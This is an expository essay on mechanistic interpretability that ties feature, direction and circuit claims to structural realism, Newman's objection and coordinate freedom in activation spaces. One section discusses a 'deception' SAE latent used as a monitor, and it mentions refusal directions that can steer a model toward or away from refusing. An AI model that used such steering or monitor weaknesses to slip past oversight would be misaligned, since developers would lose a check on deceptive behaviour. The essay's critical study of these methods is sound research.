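# What interpretability claims about neural networks can establish about structure without naming real internal objects

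## Features, directions, circuits and the claims made with them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the computation inside it. Developers choose an architecture and a training procedure, but training sets the numerical weights, so the resulting system comes with no description of how it works. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) compares the job to reverse-engineering an engine or a piece of software, which involves breaking it into simpler parts, guessing what each part does, and testing the guesses.

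The obvious parts of a neural network mostly turn out to be the wrong ones for interpreting it, so researchers have proposed others, such as features, directions and circuits. It is often unclear how much readers are agreeing to when they accept a report that uses these terms.

### What gets called a unit

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and passes a new list to the next. The list at one layer for one input is an *activation*, and it helps to treat it as a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, there is one such list for every token, which may be a word or part of a word. Each transformer layer adds its results to the list it received, so an early layer's results can still be present many layers later.

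A *feature* is, loosely, a piece of information that some part of an activation carries. Writers disagree about which part. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) report that the word is used for neurons, directions, the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders and the components of circuits, and they attribute this to a genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

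A neuron, in this usage, is one entry of the list. If some entry were large exactly when the text mentioned dogs, there would be a good case for calling it the dog neuron. Many neurons do not behave so neatly. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars; the field's word for this is polysemantic. One way it can come about is almost trivial. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, start with two features on two neurons, one each, and turn the whole arrangement by 45 degrees. Now both neurons respond to both features, although the features still lie at right angles to each other and turning the arrangement back recovers everything. (In some layers the neurons do have a special status, because the network applies a nonlinear function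 to each entry separately.)

Researchers can look for *directions*, which are lines in activation space along which some property varies. If *a* is the activation and *v* is a unit vector along the line, the dot product *a·v* measures how far the activation extends in the direction of *v*. A neuron is the special case in which the line runs along an axis.

There may also be more features than dimensions, in which case their directions must overlap. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a tool for this case, is a small separate network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries of a large dictionary. Its training minimises the average of ‖*a* − ψ(φ(*a*))‖² + λ‖φ(*a*)‖₁, where φ turns the activation into dictionary strengths, ψ turns the strengths back into an activation, and the λ term penalises using too much of the dictionary at once. Each dictionary entry, called a *latent*, has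 a direction and, for each input, a strength. A person or a language model then names the latent by looking at the texts on which it is most active. A second training run on the same activations can yield different latents.

A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to produce a given behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a subgraph of the network's computation, whose nodes may be whole architectural blocks or features. If the nodes are features, any doubts about those features also apply to the circuit.

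Calling something a "feature" is also a stronger claim under some definitions than others. Bereska and Gavves define features as the "fundamental units" of a network's representations, which do not break down into simpler independent factors, so finding one would be a discovery about what the network is made of. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace (a line, a plane or the higher-dimensional equivalent) a feature, even one picked at random, and leave it to further evidence whether it means anything. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure that predicts a concept and makes a causal difference to it.

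### Finding a plural direction and removing it

Suppose a language model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" and "The key to the cabinets" with "is". Researchers take the activation vector *a* from a middle layer and find a direction *v* for which *a·v* is about 4 when the subject is plural and about 0 when it is singular. The model and the numbers are invented, but the operations that follow are standard.

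*Probing* means training a simple classifier to predict a property from the activations. Here a threshold at 2 would be enough. Probing doesn't change the network, so a successful probe shows that a classifier can predict grammatical number from this layer, but not whether the model uses that information.

*Ablation* removes part of a computation and lets the rest run. Ablating a direction *v* means replacing *a* with *a* − (*a·v*)*v*, which sets the value along *v* to zero. The invented model then stops marking plural verbs and writes "The keys to the cabinet is".

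*Patching* replaces part of the activation with its value on a different input. If the researchers copy the value 4 from the activation for a plural sentence into the activation for a singular one, the model writes "The key to the cabinets are". *Steering* adds a chosen amount of the direction to the activation, giving *a* + *sv*, whatever the input. Ablation, patching and steering are all interventions because each directly changes part of the internal state.

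Hao and Linzen (2023) ran an experiment close to this in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, using BERT, an older language model with 768-dimensional activations. They trained a linear probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones, removed the direction it found, and trained another probe on what remained, repeating this until they had a "number subspace" of up to eight dimensions. Then they subtracted α times the activation's component in that subspace. Setting α = 1 erases the component, and setting α to 2 or more should move the activation to the opposite grammatical number.

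If the intervention erased number, BERT should choose correctly between "is" and "are" about 50% of the time, whereas if it reversed number, accuracy should fall towards zero. The invented model, which writes "is" for everything, would also score 50% on a balanced test. At layer 8, with α = 5 and all eight dimensions, BERT's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 15.4%. Intervening in the same subspace on words other than nouns and verbs did not make BERT worse at predicting those words, whereas intervening in a random eight-dimensional subspace multiplied its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 52.8 on average.

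### Three readings of the missing plural

Once the invented model has stopped writing "are", one cautious conclusion is an *information claim*, that the verb depends on information about number that is present at this layer. This claim doesn't mention the direction *v*, but the ablation alone still doesn't establish it. Removing *v* might have damaged the activation so badly that the model fell back on the more common verb, and the 52.8 for random subspaces shows that such damage is possible. A probe wouldn't be enough either. Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusals of harmful requests to show that a layer can predict a behaviour because something earlier in the network drives both.

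A stronger claim is the *direction claim* that *v* carries the number information. It gives the dependence a location, and it can be false when the information claim is true. In BERT, the effect grew with the number of dimensions, and the place to intervene depended on the sentence and the layer. When the subject was the only word that showed its number, Hao and Linzen could bring accuracy close to zero by intervening at the subject alone, in any layer up to the sixth. When the sentence contained another cue, such as a second verb agreeing with the subject, that intervention had no effect, which they take to show that the encoding had spread to other positions. By the last layer it had moved to the position of the missing verb. The 84.6% at layer 8 came from intervening at every position; intervening at the subject alone in that layer left BERT 57.5% correct across all the test sentences.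 A search for a single direction at the subject would therefore have missed the encoding in some sentences and some layers. Something similar may hold more widely, since probes trained on different datasets can return different directions for the same concept. According to Joshi and colleagues, each of these directions is a partial view of a larger subspace.

A further claim, the one that appears in the abstract and the press release, is that the model contains a *plural feature*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) separates the vehicle of a representation, which is the thing inside the network, from its content, which is the thing outside that it is about. The term "plural feature" does not distinguish the two, so it hides some of what this claim adds. Even if *v* is a good vehicle, its content might be "more than one thing", "noun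 ending in -s", or merely "takes *are*". A test set full of nouns like "keys" and "cabinets" will not separate these possibilities, but one with "sheep" and "scissors" might.

The claim about the vehicle is no more secure. Suppose that two things make the invented model favour "are", a plural ending on the noun and a word like "these" or "many" in front of it. The model records the ending along a direction *u*₁ and the word in front along a perpendicular direction *u*₂, and the later layers choose the verb by adding the two amounts. If *v* is the direction halfway between *u*₁ and *u*₂, the sum *a·u*₁ + *a·u*₂ equals √2 times *a·v*, so removing *v* removes the sum for every sentence. Patching and steering along *v* also work as before. These results fit a model with a single plural feature along *v*, but they fit equally well a model with two features, neither of which is "plural", where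 *v* is only a direction the experimenters chose. Even a push along *u*₁ alone changes the verb by the same amount under both descriptions.

### Objects, structure and what evidence can fix

An *object claim* states that a particular internal item, such as a feature, exists in the network as a real unit. "The model contains a plural feature" is one. A *structural claim* states that certain relations or causal dependencies hold in the network, whatever items stand in them. The information claim is plainly structural. The direction claim can go either way. If it means that the verb varies with the value along *v*, it is structural, and it is true in both stories above. If it means that *v* is one of the model's working parts, it has become an object claim without anyone announcing the change. (Philosophers of science will recognise a relative of structural realism, the view that we may believe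 what theories say about structure but not what they say about the nature of objects.)

The two descriptions of *v* belong to the same *equivalence class*, a set of descriptions that fit the available evidence equally well. Something is *identifiable* when the evidence determines it, either uniquely or up to a stated equivalence class. The experiments can identify how the verb depends on *a·v*, because that dependence is the same in both descriptions. They cannot identify the number of features, which differs between the two, even if more sentences are run through the same test.

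A different kind of test might show whether *u*₁ and *u*₂ represent a single feature. If the model used *u*₁ without *u*₂ when asked to spell the noun, pushing along the two directions would affect the spelling differently, which would be evidence against the single-feature account. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a magnetised iron filing and an ordinary one, which look alike, weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, likewise treat identifiability as a property of the whole interpretability task, including the choice of behaviour, and not of the network alone. They trace many of the field's failures to methods that report one arbitrary member of an equivalence class, and they want researchers to report the whole class.

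Shi and colleagues draw a related distinction when they grade claims about features. A decoder may recover the feature values accurately while the directions that generated them remain unidentifiable, and recovering a direction does not establish how the network uses it. Causal abstraction compares interventions on the network with interventions on a simpler causal model, so that researchers can state exactly which dependencies an intervention has tested.

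### A latent with the name "deception"

Whether a label is accurate matters little for a feature labeled "plural verbs", but it matters more for an SAE latent labeled "deception". Researchers usually support such a label by showing that the description predicts which texts will activate the latent. That is evidence of correlation, and Joshi and colleagues note that descriptions can score well on this test even for random structure.

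The label "deception" also implies things that nobody tested. Williams and colleagues give the standard philosophical account, on which to deceive is to cause a false belief intentionally, and to lie is to assert something one does not believe. Fiction, jokes and honest mistakes contain falsehoods without being lies. A latent that was active on all of these, and on encyclopedia articles about fraud, could easily be named "deception". It would carry some information that goes with deceptive text, but the name also implies that the model has intentions or beliefs of the relevant kind, which is a separate and much disputed matter.

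Whether the latent is a real deception unit matters more for some uses than for others. A monitor that raises an alarm when the latent is active can work even if it isn't, as long as the correlation with deception holds on new inputs, though Barez and colleagues observe that someone still has to intervene to find out whether an alarm is false. Deleting the latent and declaring the model honest requires much more than a correlation. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing need not be the only representation of refusal, or the whole of it. Similarly, a developer who removes one route to deception and believes it was the only one may well stop looking for others.

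This kind of overreading seems to be common. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of each claim with the kind of evidence behind it and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They had to judge a claim's strength from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which researchers in the field may use largely out of habit. They attribute the problem more to the field's young terminology than to its findings, but readers outside the field have only the wording to go on.

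The cautious course would be to claim only that the output depends on certain information at a given layer, and perhaps that this dependence runs through a particular direction, without claiming that a plural feature or a deception feature exists. It is unclear how much of either claim, if any, can be supported without assuming that such features exist.

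## Structural realism and Newman's objection

Structural realists think someone can accept what a theory claims about relations while staying uncommitted about the things that stand in them. Philosophers of science have debated this view for more than a century. The best-known objection, which the mathematician Max Newman published in 1928, is that a claim about relations is nearly empty unless it specifies which relations they are. The objection applies to any claim of the form "there is some structure of this kind in there", including such claims about neural networks.

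### Keeping the equations and dropping the ether

Scientific realists believe in the unobservable things that our best theories describe, such as electrons and fields. Their main argument is that the success of science would otherwise be a miracle. The main argument against them is historical. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007), Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that many past theories were successful although their central terms refer to nothing, judging by what scientists believe now. The central terms of present theories may well refer to nothing too.

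John Worrall proposed structural realism in 1989 as a way of taking both arguments seriously, and his example was nineteenth-century optics. Augustin Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid filling all of space. James Clerk Maxwell's later theory made light a wave in the electromagnetic field, which is nothing like an elastic solid. But Fresnel's equations for how much light a surface reflects also follow from Maxwell's theory. For one of the two polarisations of light, the ratio of the reflected wave's amplitude to the incoming wave's is, ignoring its sign,

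sin(*i* − *r*) / sin(*i* + *r*),

where *i* is the angle at which the light arrives and *r* the angle at which it carries on into the glass, both measured from the perpendicular to the surface. If *i* is 60° and *r* about 35°, the ratio is about 0.42. For Fresnel this number compared two movements of the ether, and for Maxwell it compares two electric field strengths. Worrall concluded that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content", and that we should believe the equations without believing either story about what is waving.

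In a rougher example, chemists once explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that does not exist. Yet they classed burning, breathing and the calcination of metals as one kind of process, and smelting as its reverse, and Lavoisier's oxygen theory kept that classification.

Not everyone draws Worrall's conclusion from such cases. Scientists may keep old equations because they are useful, and Stemeroff (2022) takes up Stathis Psillos's worry that retaining structure may be no more than "a pragmatic feature of scientific practice". Psillos also argued that Fresnel's word "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along, in which case the object survived too. Saatsi (2005) uses the same transition from Fresnel to Maxwell to support a rival view, that realists should believe in the properties that made a theory succeed, whatever has those properties.

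### What Poincaré and Russell thought we could know

Worrall attributes his view to Henri Poincaré, who wrote at the start of the twentieth century that superseded theories had captured the "true relations" between "real objects which Nature will hide forever from our eyes".

Bertrand Russell went further in *The Analysis of Matter* (1927). He began with percepts, the things a person directly sees, hears or feels, and assumed that different percepts have different causes. If someone hears notes of different pitches, their causes must also form a series, ordered by some characteristic that corresponds to pitch, though the listener need not know what it is. Russell thought all our knowledge of the unperceived world was like this. In *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928), Newman compared such knowledge to what a blind man could be told about a picture.

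Here, two systems have the same structure if their members can be paired one to one so that members of the first are related exactly when their partners in the second are. Mathematicians call such a pairing an isomorphism. Newman gives the example of a group of people, some of whom know each other. If we draw a dot for each person and a line between the dots of any two who are acquainted, the drawing has the same structure as the group, even though dots are nothing like people and lines are nothing like acquaintance.

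In 1998, the philosopher James Ladyman distinguished the two main versions of structural realism. The *epistemic* version holds that objects exist and have natures of their own, but that we can know only how they are related. Its defenders disagree about how much we can know. The mildest view is that we can know the properties and relations of things, though not the things themselves. Russell held that we can know the logical pattern of the relations but not which relations they are.

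Ladyman and Steven French defend the *ontic* version, which holds that structure is all there is, or at least that objects are no more basic than the relations between them. Much of the motivation comes from quantum mechanics. Two electrons in the singlet state have opposite spins along any direction measured, yet neither has a definite spin of its own, so the relation does not seem to rest on facts about each electron. Critics reply that there cannot be relations without things to be related. Some ontic structural realists answer that these things may themselves turn out to be structures, while others keep the objects but deny them any properties beyond their relations.

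Suppose that every experiment on the invented language model with the plural direction is consistent with the model having either one feature or two. An epistemic structural realist would say that there is a fact about how many features the model has, but that the experiments do not reveal it. An ontic structural realist could say that there is nothing more to know once someone has described all the dependencies.

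### The Ramsey sentence

To state a theory's structural content exactly, philosophers often use a device of Frank Ramsey's. Write the theory as one long sentence Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *T*₁, …, *T*ₘ), in which the *O*s are words for observable things and the *T*s are theoretical terms such as "electron". Then replace each theoretical term with a variable and put "there is something that" in front:

∃*t*₁ … ∃*t*ₘ Θ(*O*₁, …, *O*ₙ; *t*₁, …, *t*ₘ).

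The result is the theory's *Ramsey sentence*. Demopoulos and Friedman say in *The Concept of Structure in The Analysis of Matter* (1985) that Russell was in effect prepared to accept the Ramsey sentence as the proper statement of scientific knowledge.

A small theory of the invented model shows how it works. The theory is that whenever the subject is plural, the plural feature is active, and whenever the plural feature is active, the model writes "are". Let *P* stand for runs of the model with a plural subject, *F* for runs in which the feature is active, and *A* for runs in which the model writes "are". Then the theory is

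every *P* is an *F*, and every *F* is an *A*.

The theory's Ramsey sentence is "There is some property such that every run with a plural subject has it, and every run that has it ends in 'are'". This sentence drops the name "plural feature" but still implies that something plays the feature's role. It also has the same observable consequence as the theory, that "are" follows plural subjects. It therefore seems to be what someone who believed in the dependence but had doubts about the feature would want.

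### Three objects and 512 relations

Newman's objection depends on what counts as a relation. In the logic Russell used, any set of pairs is a relation, even if the pairs have nothing in common.

A kettle, a coin and the Moon form nine ordered pairs, counting each object paired with itself. A relation either includes or leaves out each pair, so there are 2⁹ = 512 relations among the three objects. The claim that some relation puts them in a line, with one first, one second and one third, is true because {(kettle, coin), (coin, Moon), (kettle, Moon)} is such a relation. There are five more, one for each of the other orders. The claim that some relation runs round the three objects in a circle is also true, because {(kettle, coin), (coin, Moon), (Moon, kettle)} does so.

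Two relations have the same pattern if they differ only in which object occupies which place. The 512 relations fall into 104 patterns, and any three objects have all 104. A claim of this sort can therefore be false only if the number of objects is wrong. For example, no relation can arrange three objects in a line of four.

The same goes for larger collections. If some set of *n* things could have a pattern *W*, we can pair those things with the *n* objects of interest and copy the relation across, so that those objects have *W* too. Newman took Russell to hold that we can say only that the external world has structure *W* under some relation. But that is true of any collection with enough members. In Demopoulos and Friedman's words, "only cardinality questions are open to discovery", meaning questions about how many things there are.

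The problem remains even when we know which objects the theory describes. In the example, we know that the objects are a kettle, a coin and the Moon, but the claim that some relation puts them in a line is still empty. The claim that *heavier than* puts them in a line is informative, because it would have been false if two of them had weighed the same. But whoever makes this claim knows which relation they are talking about, so they know more than structure.

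Newman still thought that structure was important. He suggested that "matter consists of atoms" is itself a structural claim, like the claim that the London Underground can be described by a plan of each station and a map that shows every station as a dot. Physicists had to look for evidence that matter was like this, so any philosophy that implies they could have found out by counting must be mistaken.

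Russell seems to have agreed. In a letter to Newman dated 24 April 1928, reprinted by Demopoulos and Friedman, he called his statements that we know only structure "either false or trivial" and wrote that he had not really meant them. He had always assumed that certain relations, such as overlapping in space and time, could hold between percepts and unperceived events as well as among percepts. The printed letter may be inaccurate in its details, because Landini (2017) argues in *Well-Ordering in the Russell–Newman Controversy* that it is missing a crucial "not". According to *Is Structure Not Enough*, Newman's paper then went almost unnoticed until Demopoulos and Friedman revived it.

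### Deciding which relations count

The natural response is that {(kettle, coin), (coin, Moon), (Moon, kettle)} is just a list, not a real relation. Restricting structural claims to real relations might give them content again.

Newman anticipated this. A relation is fictitious if its only property is that it holds between the things it holds between, like the list above. He then imagined four events named *a*, *α*, *β* and *γ*, and asked for a relation that connects the first event to each of the others and makes no other connections. "Has a name from a different alphabet" is such a relation. It isn't fictitious, since it has a meaning apart from the list of pairs, but it is plainly not what a physicist is looking for. Demopoulos and Friedman show that, given some way of identifying the objects, anyone can turn a listed relation into a "real" one.

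So the structural realist has to exclude trivial relations as well as fictitious ones. This is hard for someone who claims to know only the relations' pattern, because the trivial relation and the important one have the same pattern. Newman thought it absurd to treat importance as a basic quality of the world. Rudolf Carnap came close to doing so in the same year. In his *Aufbau* he wanted to allow only "founded" relations, roughly the natural ones that someone could experience, and he proposed to count foundedness as a basic concept of logic. Demopoulos and Friedman side with Newman on this.

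*Natural* and *causal* relations look like better candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a proposal along these lines to Joseph Melia and Juha Saatsi (2006). It also reports William Demopoulos's objections that theories can make significant claims about relations that aren't natural, and that a theory in its original wording is meaningful whether or not anyone believes in natural relations. Neither objection seems to refute the more modest point that "some *causal* relation has pattern *W*" can be false when "some relation has pattern *W*" cannot.

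However, the proposal requires us to say what makes a relation causal, and that is knowledge about the relation beyond its pattern. Newman concluded that Russell needed direct knowledge of what it means for two unperceived events to be causally next to each other. Given that relation, claims about structure have content, but we can no longer hold that we know *only* structure. Newman also pointed out that restricting the relations isn't enough without some reason to think that the permitted relations don't together produce every possible pattern.

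Other replies to Newman try to assume less. *Understanding Russell's Response to Newman* recommends taking relations "in intension", defined by what they mean rather than by which pairs they cover, and argues that this escapes the objection without claiming more knowledge of external relations than Russell did. This rules out relations given only as lists of pairs. But "has a name from a different alphabet" also has a meaning, so intension alone does not separate it from the relations that matter. *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited* (2012) gives priority to the structure that emerged as the observations came in, over structures that someone later constructs from it. This would give lower priority to the alphabet relation, which depends on names being assigned first. It is less clear why the order in which people learned things should show which relation is real.

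Researchers who study neural networks are better placed than Russell was. They can inspect the weights and activations, and the order of computation limits which values can influence which. They can also change a value and observe the effect, so "changing this changes that" is a relation with a known meaning. Newman's objection applies again when researchers decide which quantities computed from the activations may stand in that relation. Without limits on those quantities, almost any algorithm can be matched to almost any network.

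### Keeping the observable words

Newman's argument is strongest when every term has been replaced by a variable. A Ramsey sentence keeps the observational terms, so it cannot be true of just anything, but it still has less content than it seems to.

According to the Ramsey sentence above, there is some property such that every run with a plural subject has it, and every run that has it ends in "are". If the model writes "are" after every plural subject, the property *having a plural subject* meets both conditions, and we can know this without looking inside the model. If the model gets even one plural subject wrong, no property meets both. So the Ramsey sentence is true exactly when the model writes "are" after every plural subject, and it adds nothing about the inside of the model.

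Demopoulos and Friedman make the same point about theories in general. If a theory is consistent and all its observable consequences are true, its Ramsey sentence is also true, provided there are the right number of objects. Two theories with the same observable consequences would then be equally true, even if they described the unobservable world differently. On this analysis, Russell's attempt to defend realism about the unperceived world results in a version of the empiricism he was trying to abandon.

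According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Worrall and Elie Zahar accept that a Ramsey sentence expresses only empirical content and maintain that this is enough for a kind of realism. That is a large concession in physics, where the point was to believe something about what lies behind the observations. It may be a smaller one in interpretability, because the observations can include what the model writes after someone has ablated or patched part of an activation. The structural claim then summarises how the model behaves under all those interventions as well as on ordinary text, but it still does not establish which internal items are real.

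Another suggestion is to replace fewer words with variables. Melia and Saatsi, along with Pierre Cruse, see no reason to replace predicates such as "extended", which apply to both observable and unobservable things. The sentence must then be true of a particular relation or property that we already understand. Demopoulos replied in 2011 that the sentence's content still amounts to the theory's observational content plus a claim about numbers. Even if he is wrong, keeping such words means claiming to know something non-structural about unobserved things, much as Russell did in his letter.

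David Lewis's treatment of theoretical terms adds a second theory. *Functionalism as a Species of Reduction* (Butterfield and Gomes 2020) illustrates this with pain. Everyday psychology describes pain by its role, which includes what causes it and what it makes people do. Neurophysiology independently describes a brain state that fills this role, and philosophers' stock example is the firing of C-fibres. If exactly one thing fills the role, then pain is the firing of C-fibres. The second theory gives a separate way to find out what fills the role, but it does so by identifying the object, which the structural realist hoped to avoid. Lewis's treatment also needs a unique occupant, which the small theory of the plural feature doesn't guarantee. If the model sometimes writes "are" after a singular subject, several different sets of runs satisfy that theory's Ramsey sentence.

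A similar problem affects the idea that a scientific model is simply a piece of mathematics with the same structure as the world. *Stating Maths-First Realism* discusses David Wallace's recent defence of a view of this kind and objects that almost any system has some structure isomorphic to a given model. The paper argues that philosophers who try to pick out the intended match end up describing in words which part of the model stands for what.

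### Doing without the objects

Ladyman and Don Ross argued in 2007 that Newman's objection doesn't arise for ontic structural realism, because they reject the assumption that a relation is a set of pairs. Newman's construction groups given objects arbitrarily, so it has nothing to group if there are no objects prior to the relations.

They must then explain what makes a structure physical. Mathematics contains every pattern Newman could require, and Bas van Fraassen argues that without objects, there is no distinction between pure mathematics and physics. Many ontic structural realists answer that the world's structure is *modal*, meaning that it includes what would happen under other conditions and what could not happen at all. For example, Newton's explanation of why the same side of the Moon always faces the Earth survives in current physics, along with its consequences for what would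 happen if things were different, even though general relativity has replaced his theory of gravity.

That answer seems reasonable, but it depends on the modal relations rather than on denying that objects exist. The claim that things are related somehow is trivial whether or not there are objects, while a claim about what would change if something else were different can be false in either case. An epistemic structural realist who allowed such counterfactual claims could answer Newman equally well and still believe in objects.

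## What stays the same when a network's coordinates change

A structural claim about a neural network needs a rule for which quantities it may relate. One reasonable rule is to exclude any quantity that can change while all the network's outputs stay the same. This rule often excludes the angle between two directions, which is a problem because interpretability researchers routinely measure angles.

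### The same outputs from different coordinates

Write *h* for the activation at some layer, and suppose that the next layer starts by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, so that *y* = *Wh*. Let *D* be any invertible matrix, which means that another matrix, *D*⁻¹, undoes its effect. Now replace *h* by *Dh* and *W* by *WD*⁻¹. The next layer computes

(*WD*⁻¹)(*Dh*) = *Wh* = *y*,

so *y* is the same for every input, and so is everything the network goes on to compute from it.

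The invented language model shows what this does to directions. In the version with two perpendicular directions, *u*₁ stands for a plural ending and *u*₂ for a word like "these" in front of the noun. Restricted to those two dimensions, *h* = (*p*, *q*), where *p* is the amount for the ending and *q* the amount for the word in front. The verb depends on the sum *y* = *p* + *q*, so *W* is the single row [1 1]. The matrix *D* with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) turns (*p*, *q*) into (*p* + *q*, *q*), and *WD*⁻¹ = [1 0].

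| Text | *h* | *y* before | *Dh* | *y* after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the keys | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| these sheep | (0, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| these keys | (1, 1) | 2 | (2, 1) | 2 |

The direction for the ending stays at (1, 0), but the direction for the word in front moves from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 1/√2, or about 0.71. A researcher could report that the original model keeps the two cues at right angles and that the altered model treats them as similar. The altered model also has what looks like a plural neuron, because its first entry holds the total and the next layer uses only that entry. The original has no such neuron, but both models write the same verb in every sentence.

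Cain (2026) made changes of this kind to real networks in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*. In a small network that classifies handwritten digits, no output score moved by more than about 0.000015 and every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between pairs of activations changed by 0.13 on average. Cain also listed the ten images with the most similar activations to each image, before and after the change. The average overlap between the two lists (shared entries divided by all distinct entries) was 0.72, so roughly eight of the ten neighbours stayed. An image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, lost neighbours at about the same rate.

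### Where the freedom stops

The calculation works because *h* is only multiplied by matrices. Many layers also apply a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive entries and replaces negative ones with zero. Applying ReLU and then *D* to (1, −1) gives (1, 0), but applying *D* and then ReLU gives (0, 0). The next layer cannot undo a change like *D* if a ReLU comes in between.

Two kinds of change leave a ReLU network's output the same. One is reordering the neurons, and the other is multiplying a neuron's value by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number. Terin (2026), in *Scale redundancy and soft gauge fixing in positively homogeneous neural networks*, applied 200 random rescalings to a small trained network, and the average change in its output never exceeded about 10⁻¹⁷, which is rounding error.

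A layer with ReLUs therefore has a *privileged basis*, a set of axes that the architecture treats differently from other directions. "This neuron is off for this input" stays true under reordering and rescaling, so it doesn't merely reflect someone's choice of coordinates. That is a decent argument for making object claims about neurons. But it shows only that the network processes each axis separately. An axis need not correspond to something a person would recognise, as with the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

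In a transformer, the main list of activations, to which every layer adds its results, has no ReLU acting on it directly, but it passes through normalisation layers, which divide *h* by its size. A rotation doesn't change the size, so later weights can undo it. The matrix *D* keeps the length of (1, 0) the same but makes (0, 1) longer by a factor of 1.41, so its effect on the size depends on the input, and no fixed set of weights can correct for that. Normalisation therefore largely limits the freedom to rotations and reflections, though some normalisation layers also subtract the average entry, which singles out one more direction. Angles between directions in this list stay the same under these changes, but the individual axes still have no special status.

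In the attention heads of the same transformer, angles are again arbitrary. An attention head computes how much one token draws on another from the dot product of two vectors, a query and a key. Multiplying every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse of Λ's transpose leaves all the dot products unchanged. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that angles between keys are therefore not a property of what the model computes. In models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, fewer matrices leave the dot products unchanged, but some of them still alter angles. Their example is KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. KeyDiff could discard different tokens under two sets of weights that compute exactly the same function. Yao and colleagues dispute that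 the geometry of the keys explains why KeyDiff works, but not that it works.

### "But the weights are fixed"

One objection is that nobody applied *D* to the network. Training produced one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are facts about the trained network, even if an equivalent network could have different angles.

Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that such facts concern one set of weights and the training run that produced it. Attributing the geometry to something more general requires showing that it recurs with different random seeds and in other training runs, which they say researchers rarely do.

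For some purposes, such as steering a deployed model, only that model matters. But explaining a network's outputs also requires considering other networks that give the same outputs. If only one of two such networks keeps two features at right angles, the right angle can't be necessary for those outputs.

Training may also favour some coordinates over others, in which case the angles would not be accidental. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, study this in a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input with one matrix and rebuilds it with another. Many pairs of matrices do this equally well, and they differ from one another by some invertible *D*. The paper proves that if training follows the gradient in vanishingly small steps, a certain combination of the two matrices keeps its initial value throughout. The random starting weights therefore continue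 to affect the final angles, and more data doesn't remove this effect. It also proves that with weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, all the best solutions for a given dataset have the same angles and distances.

So whether an angle is arbitrary can depend on how the network was trained. It is unclear how far this applies to large models, because several predictions in the same paper failed on trained networks that did not meet the theorems' assumptions.

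### Which claims survive

Much of this bears on the *linear representation hypothesis*, the idea that networks represent properties as directions in activation space. Yao and colleagues argue that it is a family of claims. One is that changing a property, such as going from singular to plural, adds roughly the same vector each time. Another is that a weighted sum of an activation's entries recovers the property. A third is that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by a strength. Another version uses subspaces, because some properties need more than one dimension. For example, researchers have found the days of the week arranged in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

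None of these claims involves an angle, and all of them remain true under any invertible *D*, as long as the vectors involved change in the right way. Vectors that are added to activations change differently from vectors used in dot products with them. In the original two-dimensional model, adding (1, 0) to an activation adds a plural ending, and taking the dot product with (1, 0) measures how much of the ending is present. After the change of coordinates, the activation (*p*, *q*) becomes (*p* + *q*, *q*). Adding an ending still means adding (1, 0), but measuring it now means subtracting the second entry from the first, which is a dot product with (1, −1). The steering vector and the probe used to be identical, and now their cosine is 0.71. Because steering vectors and probes are lists of numbers of the same length, researchers often compare them by cosine, or steer with a probe's weights,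 without saying what justifies doing so.

Edits must also be converted when the coordinates change. Ablating the ending in the original model sets *p* to zero and leaves *y* = *q*, so "these sheep" still gets "are". The equivalent edit in the altered model takes (*p* + *q*, *q*) to (*q*, *q*), which has the same effect because *y* is again *q*. But the standard recipe for ablation, which replaces *h* with *h* − (*h·v*)*v*, gives (0, *q*) in the altered model for *v* = (1, 0), and *y* is then zero for every sentence. The model would stop marking plurals altogether, and a researcher might well conclude that the noun's ending had been the only cue. The recipe depends on which directions are perpendicular to *v*, and changing the coordinates changes which ones are.

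Yao and colleagues find a related slip in a well-known study of refusals by Arditi and colleagues. The study added a vector to the activation at full length and, separately, removed the part of the activation that lay along the same vector's direction. The vector's length affects only the addition. Both interventions worked, and the study reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, but they support slightly different claims.

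The table below sorts some common quantities as Yao and colleagues do. Each row allows fewer coordinate changes than the one above, so more quantities stay the same.

| Permitted change | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map | The dimension of a subspace; whether one subspace contains another; the value of a suitably translated readout; the effect of a suitably translated edit |
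| Rotation, reflection and uniform rescaling | All of the above, plus cosine similarity, which feature is nearest to which, and which directions vary most |
| Rotation and reflection only | All of the above, plus lengths, distances, the size of a steering push and an SAE's reconstruction error |

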